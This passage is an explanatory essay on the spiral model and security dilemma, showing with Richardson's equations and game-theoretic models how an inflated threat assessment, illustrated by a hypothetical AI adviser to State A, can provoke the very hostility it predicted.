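# Self-fulfilling alarm and the spiral model: how an inflated threat can become a real one

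## What is the spiral model, and what does a false alarm add to it?

In the spiral model of international conflict, two states each take steps to protect themselves, but each sees the other's steps as hostile and responds in kind. Their hostility grows until they are close to war over differences they could have settled. Scholars often use the lead-up to the First World War as an example, though they disagree about how well the model fits it. A false alarm can start such a spiral when a government receives a warning that overstates its rival's hostility, acts on it, and frightens the rival into behaving as the warning described, which makes the warning look correct.

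### The security dilemma

The spiral model builds on an older idea, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) started with groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Such groups must worry about attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins.

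Around the same time, the historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament, which he called "Hobbesian fear". According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield argued in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations* that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz, by contrast, believed that leaders who understood the dilemma could soften it.

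Jervis (1978) gave the idea its best-known illustration in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states seldom have precautions that harmless. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its fleet to use against Britain, but the British tended to forget that German colonies and trade were already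 vulnerable to the Royal Navy in any quarrel.

Good intentions do not solve the problem, because governments cannot bind their successors. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that even a state certain of its neighbour's goodwill today has to allow for the neighbour changing its mind later, and cannot credibly promise to stay peaceful itself. He adds that a state may commit the same hostile act because it hopes to gain or because it fears a loss, so an outsider who sees only its behaviour can rarely tell which motive it has.

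### One warning, two opposite answers

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set the spiral model against a rival account, which later writers call the deterrence model, in which conflict comes from an aggressor who is encouraged by weakness and restrained by firmness. An MIT course handout based on the book, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, treats the two as mirror images. In both, a government adopts a policy in the false expectation that it will improve the other side's behaviour. In the spiral model, the mistaken policy is punishment. The target becomes angry or frightened, and the punisher decides that the punishment was too mild and increases it, which makes things worse. In the deterrence model, the mistaken policy is appeasement. The other side concludes that its threats worked and makes more of them, and it may then disbelieve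 the appeaser's final warning and go too far.

If a government hears that its neighbour is massing troops near the border, the deterrence model says it should reinforce the border, since a conciliatory gesture would invite further demands. Under the spiral model, it should reassure the neighbour, because the troops may be there out of fear, which reinforcements would confirm. According to the handout, sometimes both policies would work and sometimes neither would. But often one succeeds where the other does harm, and which one succeeds depends on things like the rival's aims and strength.

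Jervis (1988) argues in *War and Misperception* that the heated dispute between supporters of the spiral and deterrence models is less about theory than about what a particular state intends. A threat assessment therefore has more influence than it may seem to have. Leaders who accept that a rival is bent on aggression have, in practice, accepted the deterrence model for that rival, and they need little further debate to decide on firmness. If the assessment is wrong, they will respond to a state that is mainly afraid as if it were an aggressor.

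### Three kinds of spiral

The political scientist Van Evera sorted spirals by their causes in *Three Types of Spirals* and complained that Jervis had not spelled out the elements of a spiral.

In some spirals, nobody makes a mistake. A state knows that its defences threaten its neighbour and expects a hostile reply, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe, and the neighbour responds as expected. Van Evera regards such conflicts as tragedies and prefers to call them "security dilemma" conflicts. He keeps "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, though in common usage any self-feeding conflict counts as a spiral.

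Other spirals grow from a false belief about threats in general. Some leaders think that states usually join the stronger side, when more often they resist it. These leaders threaten or punish a rival because they expect it to give way. The rival becomes more hostile, and the leaders punish it more heavily. Van Evera names Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay among those who held this belief.

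A state can also injure a rival without knowing it, because it misunderstands what the rival needs. In 1950, as American forces advanced through Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, American leaders did not understand that China considered it vital to keep them away. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought the Chinese knew that the United States was no threat to them and so would not intervene. When they did, Jervis writes, American leaders could explain it only by China's unremitting hostility.

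An inflated alarm is a threat assessment higher than the evidence available at the time supports. It can most easily start a spiral of the Yalu kind. Leaders who have heard that the rival is aggressive will not look for the rival's fears, so they do not notice when their own moves feed them. When the rival replies with hostility, they can explain it as the aggression they had heard about. An inflated alarm can also set off a spiral of threats, but only if leaders believe that punishment will work. The alarm only gives them the idea that there is something to punish, so the belief that punishment will work has to come from the leaders themselves or from further bad advice.

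By Van Evera's definition, no misperception fuels a tragic spiral, so an alarm that overstates the threat cannot start one, although the people involved may think it has. Leaders might know, for example, that a new missile base will frighten the neighbour, but build it with regret because an inflated assessment has persuaded them that they have no choice. They see this as a tragedy, but they did have a choice, so the spiral is a blunder. It may still become a tragic one later. Once the neighbour has armed in reply, each side can accurately see the other as dangerous, and the contest can continue after everyone has forgotten the original mistake. Correcting the assessment at that stage would not by itself reduce the tension.

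### Why the belief has to be false at first

The sociologist Merton named the wider mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, and the new behaviour makes the false belief come true. In Merton's parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. He also mentions two nations whose representatives believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side meets the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

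A prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the belief behind it was false at first. If the bank was already insolvent, the rumour was simply correct. But once a bank has closed, a sound one destroyed by a rumour looks much like a bad one that failed on its own, and, in Merton's words, "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". Merton could be sure that his bank had been solvent because it was a hypothetical example.

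Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviews statistical work on American bank failures in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, in which Merton set his parable. The banks that failed already differed from the survivors in their finances, and Biggs finds little evidence that runs often brought down solvent banks. The textbook example of a self-fulfilling prophecy thus seems to have been uncommon, which is a reason for caution about suspecting one elsewhere. Economic historians could find this out because banks leave accounts from before the run. There is no comparable record of a state's hostility, and Jervis warns that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open.

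Biggs therefore restates the definition in a way that relies less on the word "false". Applied to conflict, it describes a case where one side believes the other is aggressive and attacks it for that reason, and the other fights back because of the attack. In the ordinary case, the other side was aggressive from the beginning and would have fought whatever anyone believed about it. The difference between the two cases is counterfactual, because it depends on whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs gives the example of police who charge an unruly crowd, which then fights them. There may be no clear answer to whether the crowd was "inherently" peaceable, but whether it would have gone home if the police had held back is at least a definite question, although nobody can observe the answer.

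His second condition is that at least some participants misunderstand the sequence, mistaking hostility they provoked for hostility that was there all along. This distinguishes a self-fulfilling prophecy from a convention such as driving on the left, which also sustains itself but involves no such misunderstanding.

Merton also noted the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. This can happen to a correct warning of attack if the threatened state arms in time and the attacker decides not to attack. So a government's response to a warning can make a false one come true or a true one look false.

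### Error, inflation and manufacture

An alarm can be false or inflated without being both. Jervis distinguishes between whether a perception proved accurate and whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. Calling an alarm "inflated" is a judgement of the second kind, about the step from evidence to conclusion. His example is Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could in order to overturn the status quo. Vansittart was right, but Jervis says it is not clear that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the officials who disagreed with him.

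An inflated alarm can come from an honest error or from threat inflation. An honest error, such as mistaking an exercise for a mobilisation, could as easily have gone the other way. Threat inflation is a lasting bias towards overestimating threats, and it does not require bad faith. Jervis judges that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders who know that they mean well fail to see how threatening their own measures look. They also tend to see threats in acts that a disinterested observer would consider partly cooperative. And a crisis or a new weapon attracts more attention than a quiet withdrawal of troops.

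Rewards can produce the same tilt. Biggs describes homeopaths whose remedies do nothing in themselves. The homeopaths who believe most fervently in the remedies get the best results because their patients believe too, and over time they displace their more cautious colleagues without anyone lying. Sincere alarmists could rise similarly in a government if leaders give more access to advisers who sound more urgent.

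A manufactured alarm is an inflated alarm that someone produces on purpose. Politicians may gain from provoking another state, as Biggs observes, but only if their own public believes the country is the victim of unprovoked aggression. An invented threat is harder to correct than a mistaken one because the official who invented it will also try to hide the evidence. The alarm's origin matters much less to the rival, which responds to the troops and ships it faces whether or not it knows what anyone believed.

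Overstating a threat can also seem prudent. Jervis cites Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who argued that the United States should build up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. He reasoned that if the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the arms, and if they were not, it would lose only money. The argument leaves out a third possibility, that the build-up makes a peaceful rival hostile.

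### State A, its adviser and State B

Suppose the leaders of a country, State A, rely on an AI adviser that uses intelligence reports, satellite images and diplomatic cables to assess how hostile a rival, State B, is becoming. The adviser rates B as more hostile than the evidence supports, so A's leaders put their forces on alert and move units towards the border. B's government doesn't know about the adviser, but it sees the units and calls up its reserves. The adviser then accurately reports the call-up as a hostile step.

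Later an auditor has to decide whether the warnings were sound. The natural comparison is with the baseline, B's actual level of hostility. Part of this is exogenous tension, the hostility that would have existed without the alarm. The rest is induced tension, which exists only because A's leaders acted on the alarm. Before A moved its forces, the baseline was all exogenous tension, and the auditor could have compared the warnings with that. Now the auditor can observe only the total of the two.

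Induced tension is as real as exogenous tension, and B's reservists are just as dangerous even if they were at home a month earlier. Exogenous tension does not have to come from aggression. B may have feared A's army for decades before anyone built the adviser, because of a security dilemma that the alarm did not cause.

In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis argues that the first question about most foreign-policy disputes is whether the hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is at least partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. An escalating exchange of threats does not show which is true. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s and ended in an oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor, but in Jervis's view the exchange mostly revealed that their aims were already incompatible. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the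 United States would fight rather than accept it.

The Seven Years' War, which Britain and France fought in the mid-eighteenth century, has divided scholars in the same way. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted it and that the two governments blundered into it as each tried to counter the other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America had been at stake from the start, and that the first moves were small only because each side expected an easy victory. Both accounts fit the same series of escalating moves. Jervis says that choosing between them would take detailed research and answers to a number of hypothetical questions, and A's auditor would need much the same.

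## How does a false alarm turn into a true one, step by step?

### From a false report to real evidence

The chain begins when State A's adviser reports a sharp rise in hostility from State B, although B is no more hostile than it has been for years. Such a report can appear without anyone making a mistake. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US defense secretary, argued that planners must be conservative about both the capabilities and the intentions of a possible attacker, and must assume "a worst plausible case". A planner can reasonably use that assumption to decide how large a force to build. If it reaches leaders as a forecast of what the rival will do, it is an inflated alarm.

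A's leaders must then believe the report and act differently because of it. If they had already decided to move troops to the border, the report makes no difference, and B's reply to the troops is not induced tension. Unsure leaders may still act because, like Perle, they think unnecessary precautions do little harm compared with being caught unprepared. Biggs adds that waiting for better information can itself be risky, as it is for a depositor who hears a rumour about a bank.

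A's leaders intend the deployment as a defence, but armoured units near a border can also attack, so B's government has to work out their purpose. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) suggested that governments tend to see other states' behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. B is therefore more likely to suspect a plan than to guess that the units moved because of a faulty assessment. A's leaders are unlikely to correct this impression, because they assume B can see that the deployment is defensive.

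B calls up its reserves. A step like this is not inevitable, though McNamara said, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2014) quotes, that a nuclear build-up on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions" on the other, whatever anyone intended. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, cites the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who rejected the action-reaction account and argued that states arm mainly for reasons of their own. If B's forces grow only because its arms industry wants orders, they will grow at the same rate whatever A does, and the chain breaks. It also breaks if B backs down, as supporters of the deterrence model hope.

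If B does react, A's satellites photograph its reservists mobilising, and an analyst who reads the photographs as a sign of danger is correct. But they were taken after A moved, so they don't show whether the adviser's report was right that B was hostile before then. If A's leaders treat them as confirmation of that report, they will trust the next one more and answer it with another deployment.

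### Three loops

Each pass through this loop between the states makes B more hostile than it would otherwise have been. A's estimate of the threat from B can also rise while B does nothing new, because of a loop inside A's intelligence service and another in the analyst's mind.

In an intelligence service, officials respond to an alarm by ordering more collection, which finds more signs of danger that support the alarm. Something like this seems to have happened before the Iraq war. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, partly because satellite images showed a certain type of truck at suspect sites. The commission that investigated the failure found, in a passage reproduced by the website OnTheIssues, that analysts had missed the possibility that activity at the sites may have appeared to increase because there were more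 images of them.

Suppose trucks visit a depot on ten days in every thirty. On average, a satellite that passes over on three of the thirty days will photograph them once, and one that passes over on fifteen days will photograph them five times. Sightings rise fivefold even though the trucks' habits have not changed. Analysts could see this by dividing the sightings by the number of passes, but they would need to know that number, and the commission found that collectors had not adequately explained the limits of their imagery. The KGB created a similar loop in the 1980s when it told its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack.

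Repeating a report can have the same effect as collecting more intelligence. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, frequent items on one topic in the president's daily intelligence brief made it seem that confirmation was mounting, even when they all came from the same source. Almost all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

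The loop in the analyst's mind can run without new information. Jervis argues that people fit what they learn into what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman showed subjects some playing cards with the suit colours reversed. The subjects took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. Once a wrong guess had been partly confirmed, it was very hard to correct.

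Before Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships on their way. They expected a breakout into the Atlantic and took the ships' early course as confirmation, although it fitted an invasion equally well. This habit of reading ambiguous evidence as confirmation favours whichever belief came first. Here it hid a real threat, but when an adviser raises the alarm early, it favours the alarm.

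Jervis does not think this is simply irrational. Someone with good reason to believe that a state is aggressive should be suspicious of its moves, and no theory would survive if people revised it for every awkward fact. The mistake is to count evidence that fits two explanations as support for only one of them. American analysts did this with aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, although they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

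Analysts' belief in Iraqi weapons did not bring those weapons into existence. Biggs notes that a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the other party to actually change, and that merely seeming to see a change is confirmation bias. An auditor who finds that A's estimates rose steadily therefore still has to check whether B did anything different.

The loops can reinforce one another. Analysts who read the evidence with a bias can exaggerate the threat, leaders can act on that exaggeration, and B's reaction then gives the analysts something real to interpret. Jervis argues that governments tend to credit their own influence when another state does what they want but blame that state's motives when it does not, as American leaders did when China entered the Korean War.

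### Richardson's arms-race model

A simple model can show how much of an exaggeration comes true. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His book *Arms and Insecurity* appeared in 1960, after his death. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give his two equations for the rate at which a pair of rivals arm:

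dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while α and β measure how much the cost and fatigue of its own arms restrain it. The constants g and h are grievances, which would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons. The economist Kenneth Boulding later let x and y stand for hostility (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, *A critique of the Richardson equations*, 2017), which is the more useful reading here.

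Richardson tested the equations on the military budgets of two alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. The four countries' combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points lay close to a straight line, as the equations imply. He called the fit "marvelously good", but there were only four points. Smith adds that spending could have grown in the same way if each country had been following its own internal pressures, or if both alliances had been reacting to a third country. An auditor of State A would want to know whether the alliances were reacting to each other, and the fit does not show that they were.

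Richardson himself said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Later tests of them have mostly been discouraging. Smith reports that surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship apparently broke down around the time they tested nuclear weapons. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the model to the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, an important prediction failed. The equations are therefore a poor guide to how much a particular state will react, but we can still use them to work out what follows if two states react to each other in this way.

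### A worked example

A's leaders cannot observe B's hostility directly, so they react to the adviser's report of it. Let e be the adviser's inflation, the amount it adds to the true figure. If α and β are both 1 and time moves in steps, Richardson's model becomes:

x = k(y + e) + g

y = lx + h

In each period A reacts to the latest report on B, and B then reacts to A. Let k and l both be 0.7, so that each side responds to a unit of hostility with 0.7 of a unit, and let g and h both be 3, in arbitrary units. With an accurate adviser, e is 0 and both states settle at 10, because 0.7 × 10 + 3 = 10. All 10 units of B's hostility count as exogenous tension, although 7 of them are a reaction to A. The two states therefore have a security dilemma even when the adviser makes no mistake.

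Now suppose the adviser reports B's hostility as 20 when it is actually 10. A's hostility rises to 0.7 × 20 + 3 = 17, and B's rises to 0.7 × 17 + 3 = 14.9. After one round, B's actual hostility has risen by nearly half of the ten units the adviser exaggerated. Its later path depends on the adviser's later reports, and the table shows it for three cases.

| Adviser's reports | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | In the end |
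|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 too high once, then accurate | 10 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10 |
| Held at 20 | 10 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Always 10 too high | 10 | 14.9 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 19.1 | 19.6 |

A single false report adds 4.9 to B's hostility, then 2.4, then 1.2. The effect continues after the adviser becomes accurate, because an accurate adviser has to report that B is now at 14.9, and A reacts to that. How quickly the effect fades depends on the loop gain, which is the amount of hostility that returns to a state for each unit it sends out, once the rival has reacted and the state has reacted in turn. If A sends out one extra unit, B responds with l extra units, and A responds to those with k times l. The loop gain is therefore kl, here 0.49, so a little less than half of any disturbance remains after each round.

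A standing exaggeration does more damage because each false report arrives before the effects of the earlier ones have died away. Adding up 4.9, 2.4, 1.2 and the smaller amounts that follow gives 9.6. In general, the induced part of B's hostility is:

induced tension = kl·e / (1 − kl)

B ends at about 19.6 and A at about 23.7. An auditor who compared B's final level with the adviser's first report of 20 would find the report almost exactly right, although nearly half of B's hostility exists only because A's leaders believed the adviser. The adviser now reports 29.6, which is still 10 too high.

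The same exaggeration can have a small or a very large effect, depending on how strongly the two states react to each other. If each side answers a unit of hostility with half a unit, the loop gain is 0.25 and a standing exaggeration of 10 adds 3.3 to B's hostility. If each side answers with 0.9, the gain is 0.81 and the same exaggeration adds about 43. An auditor who knew exactly how far the adviser had exaggerated would still need a good estimate of these reactions to work out how much tension the exaggeration had caused.

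B's grievance, h, stays at 3 throughout. But if A's analysts assume that A's own conduct has not affected B, they will explain the whole rise of 9.6 as a growth in grievance, from 3 to 12.6, and conclude that B has become much more aggressive. Richardson suspected that people often made this mistake, and that much of what they blamed on aggressive intentions was "really only defensiveness". In his equations, they were attributing the effects of k or l to g or h.

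These results depend on what the states react to. Beckmann and colleagues also examine a version in which each state responds to changes in the other's hostility instead of its level. If the reactions are not too strong, both states return to their base levels. A constant exaggeration would leave no lasting tension in that version, because it raises the reported figure only once. The adviser would have to keep increasing the exaggeration to keep B's hostility above its base level.

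A report that was accurate when the adviser wrote it can still do harm if it is old by the time a country acts on it. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) studied rivals that act on out-of-date figures for both the other side and themselves. Even when the loop gain is low enough for hostility to settle without a delay, a long enough delay makes it swing back and forth. They found that the critical delay is a third as long as an earlier analysis had suggested. With the coefficients used here, their formula puts it at about 0.92 of a time unit, where one unit is the time hostility would take to fall by nearly two-thirds if nothing fed it and there were no delay.

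### Why the alarm does not become wholly true

When the adviser holds its report at 20, B stops at 14.9. The report no longer follows B's behaviour, so A stays at 17 and B has nothing further to react to. If the adviser instead holds the report at 30, A goes to 24 and B to 19.8, so the report's error grows from 5.1 to 10.2.

The reason is that when the adviser holds a report fixed, B moves only part of the way towards it from its original level, by a fraction equal to the loop gain. With a gain of 0.49, B covers 49 per cent of the distance. As long as the gain is below 1, the only fixed report that B's behaviour will fully confirm is 10, which was already true. In the case of the standing exaggeration, 19.6 was close to 20 because the comparison was between an old report and B's new level, and because the loop gain happened to be close to one half. At a gain of 0.81, B would have gone far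 beyond the first report.

Yet some false alarms do come wholly true, because of thresholds that the linear model leaves out. Merton's bank failed outright once withdrawals passed a certain point. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that, past a certain level of escalation, a conflict may likewise change its nature and turn into open fighting. Suppose the adviser warns that B will attack, and B will attack only if its hostility passes 14. The false report of 20 raises B's hostility from 10 to 14.9, and B attacks. The adviser's warning of an attack has come true, even though its figure for B's hostility is still wrong.

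An alarm can also come true if the two states have more than one stable level of hostility, which Smith notes is possible when their reactions are nonlinear. A false report might then push B from a low level of hostility to a high one, where it would stay even after the adviser corrected the mistake.

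## When does the alarm run away, and when does it die out?

Game theorists often describe the security dilemma as a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch the stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will go after a hare. Two states can likewise settle into peace or mutual arming, and the outcome can depend on fear alone. A false alarm does lasting damage if it moves them from peace to mutual arming.

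### How much mistrust peace can survive

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) give each state a choice between a peaceful and an aggressive action. Each state gets a payoff of 1 if both act peacefully and 0 if both act aggressively. A state that acts aggressively against a peaceful rival gets f, which is less than 1, and the rival loses s. An ordinary state therefore does best by matching its rival's action. But some states are aggressive whatever the other does, and neither state knows which kind it faces.

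Let m be the probability, in a government's estimate, that its rival is one of the aggressive kind. If the government expects an ordinary rival to stay peaceful, it will stay peaceful too as long as

m ≤ (1 − f) / (1 − f + s)

With f at 0.5 and s at 1, the limit is one third. Suppose A's leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that B is aggressive, and the adviser then persuades them that it is 40 per cent. They arm, although B has done nothing and their own aims have not changed. If the adviser had raised their estimate only to 30 per cent, peace could have survived.

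Peace needs trust on both sides. If B's leaders know that A's estimate has passed the limit, they will arm even if they are certain that A is an ordinary state, because they expect A to arm out of fear. Both states can also arm when mistrust is low, since each will arm if it expects the other to.

The limit depends on the offence-defence balance, or how easily an attack succeeds compared with a defence. Where attack is easy, a state gains a lot by striking first and loses a lot by waiting. With f at 0.8 and s at 2, peace breaks down once either side thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that the other is aggressive. Peace can survive estimates of up to 67 per cent where defence is easy, with f at 0 and s at 0.5. The same exaggerated report could therefore start an arms race between two states that fear a surprise attack but make no difference to two with strong fortifications.

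The outcome also depends on whether the states move at the same time or in turn. If B can see A's move before choosing its own, A gains nothing from an aggressive first move, because B will respond to it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that moving in turn makes peace easier to keep, provided that B seldom mistakes a peaceful move for an aggressive one.

### When toughness invites toughness

In the stag hunt, aggression is always the best answer to aggression. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* retells an example from Thomas Schelling that has the same logic. A homeowner hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each suspects that the other might shoot first. Economists call such actions strategic complements, because more aggression from one side makes aggression more attractive to the other. In a game of chicken, the actions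 are strategic substitutes, because a driver who expects the other to keep going does better to swerve.

Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, cover both cases with one model. Being hawkish costs a leader c, an amount that varies from leader to leader and that the other side cannot see. A leader who is hawkish while the other is dovish gains u, and one who is dovish while the other is hawkish loses d. If the other side is hawkish with probability p, a leader prefers to be hawkish when

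u − c + (d − u)p > 0

If d is larger than u, a rise in p makes hawkishness more attractive and the actions are complements. If u is larger, a rise in p makes it less attractive and they are substitutes.

Baliga and Sjöström then add a provocateur, who wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. The provocateur knows how much A's leader dislikes being hawkish, but can only make a public statement. Everyone knows what the provocateur wants. One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada.

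When the actions are complements, the provocateur has a reason to speak only if A's leader is a waverer, who would be dovish if left alone but hawkish if afraid of B. B's leader therefore takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish, and turns hawkish too unless firmly opposed to doing so. A's leader foresees this and turns hawkish, as B's leader expected.

Suppose the cost c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with u at 2 and d at 6. Without a provocateur, each leader has a 33 per cent chance of being hawkish. After a provocation, A's leader is certain to be hawkish and B's has a 60 per cent chance. Even if the provocateur stays silent, the chance that B's leader is hawkish rises from 33 to 35 per cent, because B can infer that A's leader is not a waverer, which rules out some of the leaders who would have been dovish.

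When the actions are substitutes, the provocateur is powerless, because any statement that made B more hawkish would make A back down, the opposite of what the provocateur wants. A pacifist in A can then influence events by organising a peace rally that commits A to restraint, although the rally also makes B bolder. The provocateur's method still works if the chance that B will back down is small, but fails if that chance is large.

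Unlike this provocateur, an AI adviser reports privately to A's leaders, who think it knows something about B. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a private message would achieve nothing because the provocateur can influence A only by alarming B. The adviser alarms A directly, and B becomes involved when A's forces move. Whether the alarm then feeds back to A still depends on whether B responds to hawkishness by becoming more hawkish.

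If A's government publishes the adviser's warning, the words alone can also alarm B. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research by DellaVigna and colleagues on Croatian villages within range of Serbian radio. The stations broadcast nationalist programmes for Serbian listeners, but the Croatian villages that could receive them voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more anti-Serbian graffiti.

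The model also has a counterpart to loop gain. How far one leader shifts in response to the other depends on d − u and on how many possible leaders are close to changing their minds. In the example above, each side shifts by 0.4 times any shift in the other, so the loop gain is 0.16 and a disturbance soon dies out. The gain is low because leaders' costs vary so much that few leaders are near the point of indifference. If more than a quarter of them had costs within one unit of each other around that point, each side would shift by more than the other had, and a small fright could grow into a large shift by both states.

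Baliga and Sjöström (2020), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that actions are complements when conflict causes small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Weapons that favour attack therefore lower the amount of mistrust that peace can survive and also make each side more likely to respond to aggression with aggression.

### Fear without bias

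A spiral can occur without the psychological errors that Jervis described. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, assumes that states reason correctly from what they know. Some are greedy and others want only security. Each state gathers intelligence about the other that may be wrong, and neither knows what the other has learned. Greedy states are more likely to build weapons, so a build-up is real evidence of greed and should make a rival more afraid.

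In these terms, the adviser's report is faulty intelligence. It turns A from a trusting state into a fearful one, and A builds weapons. B's analysts see only the weapons, so they correctly raise their estimate of the chance that A is greedy, even though A is no greedier than before.

Tension can also fall in Kydd's model. A state that holds back from building weapons shows that it is probably not greedy, and its rival can relax. The restraint has to carry some risk to be convincing, because an aggressor would willingly make a risk-free concession. Weak states, and states that arms races and war would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to hold back. An inflated alarm can therefore do harm even if A builds nothing new, because it can lead A's leaders to drop a concession that would have reassured B.

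Kydd later concluded that conflicts between states that both want only security should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as intelligence improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for a single encounter but dispute it for states that face each other repeatedly.

### One misreading, repeated contact

Their argument depends on who knows about a mistake. Suppose each state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is aggressive, and each misreads a peaceful move as aggressive 5 per cent of the time. B keeps its forces at home, but A's adviser reports a mobilisation. A's leaders know that such reports are occasionally wrong, but the report should still raise their estimate of the chance that B is aggressive from 10 to 69 per cent, and they arm.

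B's leaders now see A arming. They realise that A may have misread B's last move, or that they may be misreading A's, so their estimate rises less, to 53 per cent. But with s at 1, a state that has to move first will stay peaceful only if its estimate is below 47 per cent, so B arms too. A's leaders would have expected B to arm whether it was aggressive or ordinary, so they learn nothing from it and have no reason to change course. Two ordinary states then remain in conflict permanently because of one false report. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap.

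If both sides can see the mistake, B knows that A is arming because of a false report. B therefore does not become more suspicious, and it stays peaceful until A reads its behaviour correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two ordinary states always reach peace eventually under these conditions. Secrecy about the adviser's report therefore helps make the trap possible. Governments seldom share such reports with a rival, and B might not believe A if A shared one.

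The trap also depends on leaders caring only about the current round. More patient leaders might risk one peaceful move to find out what B is like, since they could enjoy the benefits for years if B turned out to be an ordinary state. Kydd has shown that such a test can restore peace even when initial mistrust is too high for peace in a single encounter.

Forgetting can also end the conflict temporarily. In another version of the model, each generation of leaders knows the rival's latest move but not how the conflict began. After enough time, leaders realise that a misreading at any point could have started it, so they can infer little about the rival from the fact that they are in conflict. They try a peaceful move, and peace lasts until the next misreading.

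Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern with Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought civil wars in 1851, 1854, 1859–63 and several more times up to 1902. After about four decades of more peaceful coexistence, a much larger war began in the 1940s. It ended in 1957 with a power-sharing agreement that hard-line leaders such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez had arranged.

Better intelligence helps less than one might expect in this version. The table uses the same 10 per cent starting estimate and counts a round as conflict if either state acts aggressively.

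| Chance of misreading a peaceful move | Rounds between fresh attempts at peace | Share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 118 | 6% |

Cutting misreadings from one in a hundred to one in a thousand hardly changes the amount of conflict. Spirals start less often but last longer, because each state treats a rare sign of hostility as stronger evidence that the other is aggressive.

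An adviser's reputation has a similar effect. If the adviser in the example raised a false alarm half the time, a new alarm would raise A's estimate only from 10 to 18 per cent, and A's leaders could safely ignore it. They would start to act on its alarms once its false-alarm rate fell below about 22 per cent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with the point that signals of middling quality can be the most dangerous. Leaders believe such signals even though they are still often wrong.

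### Which military moves frighten a rival

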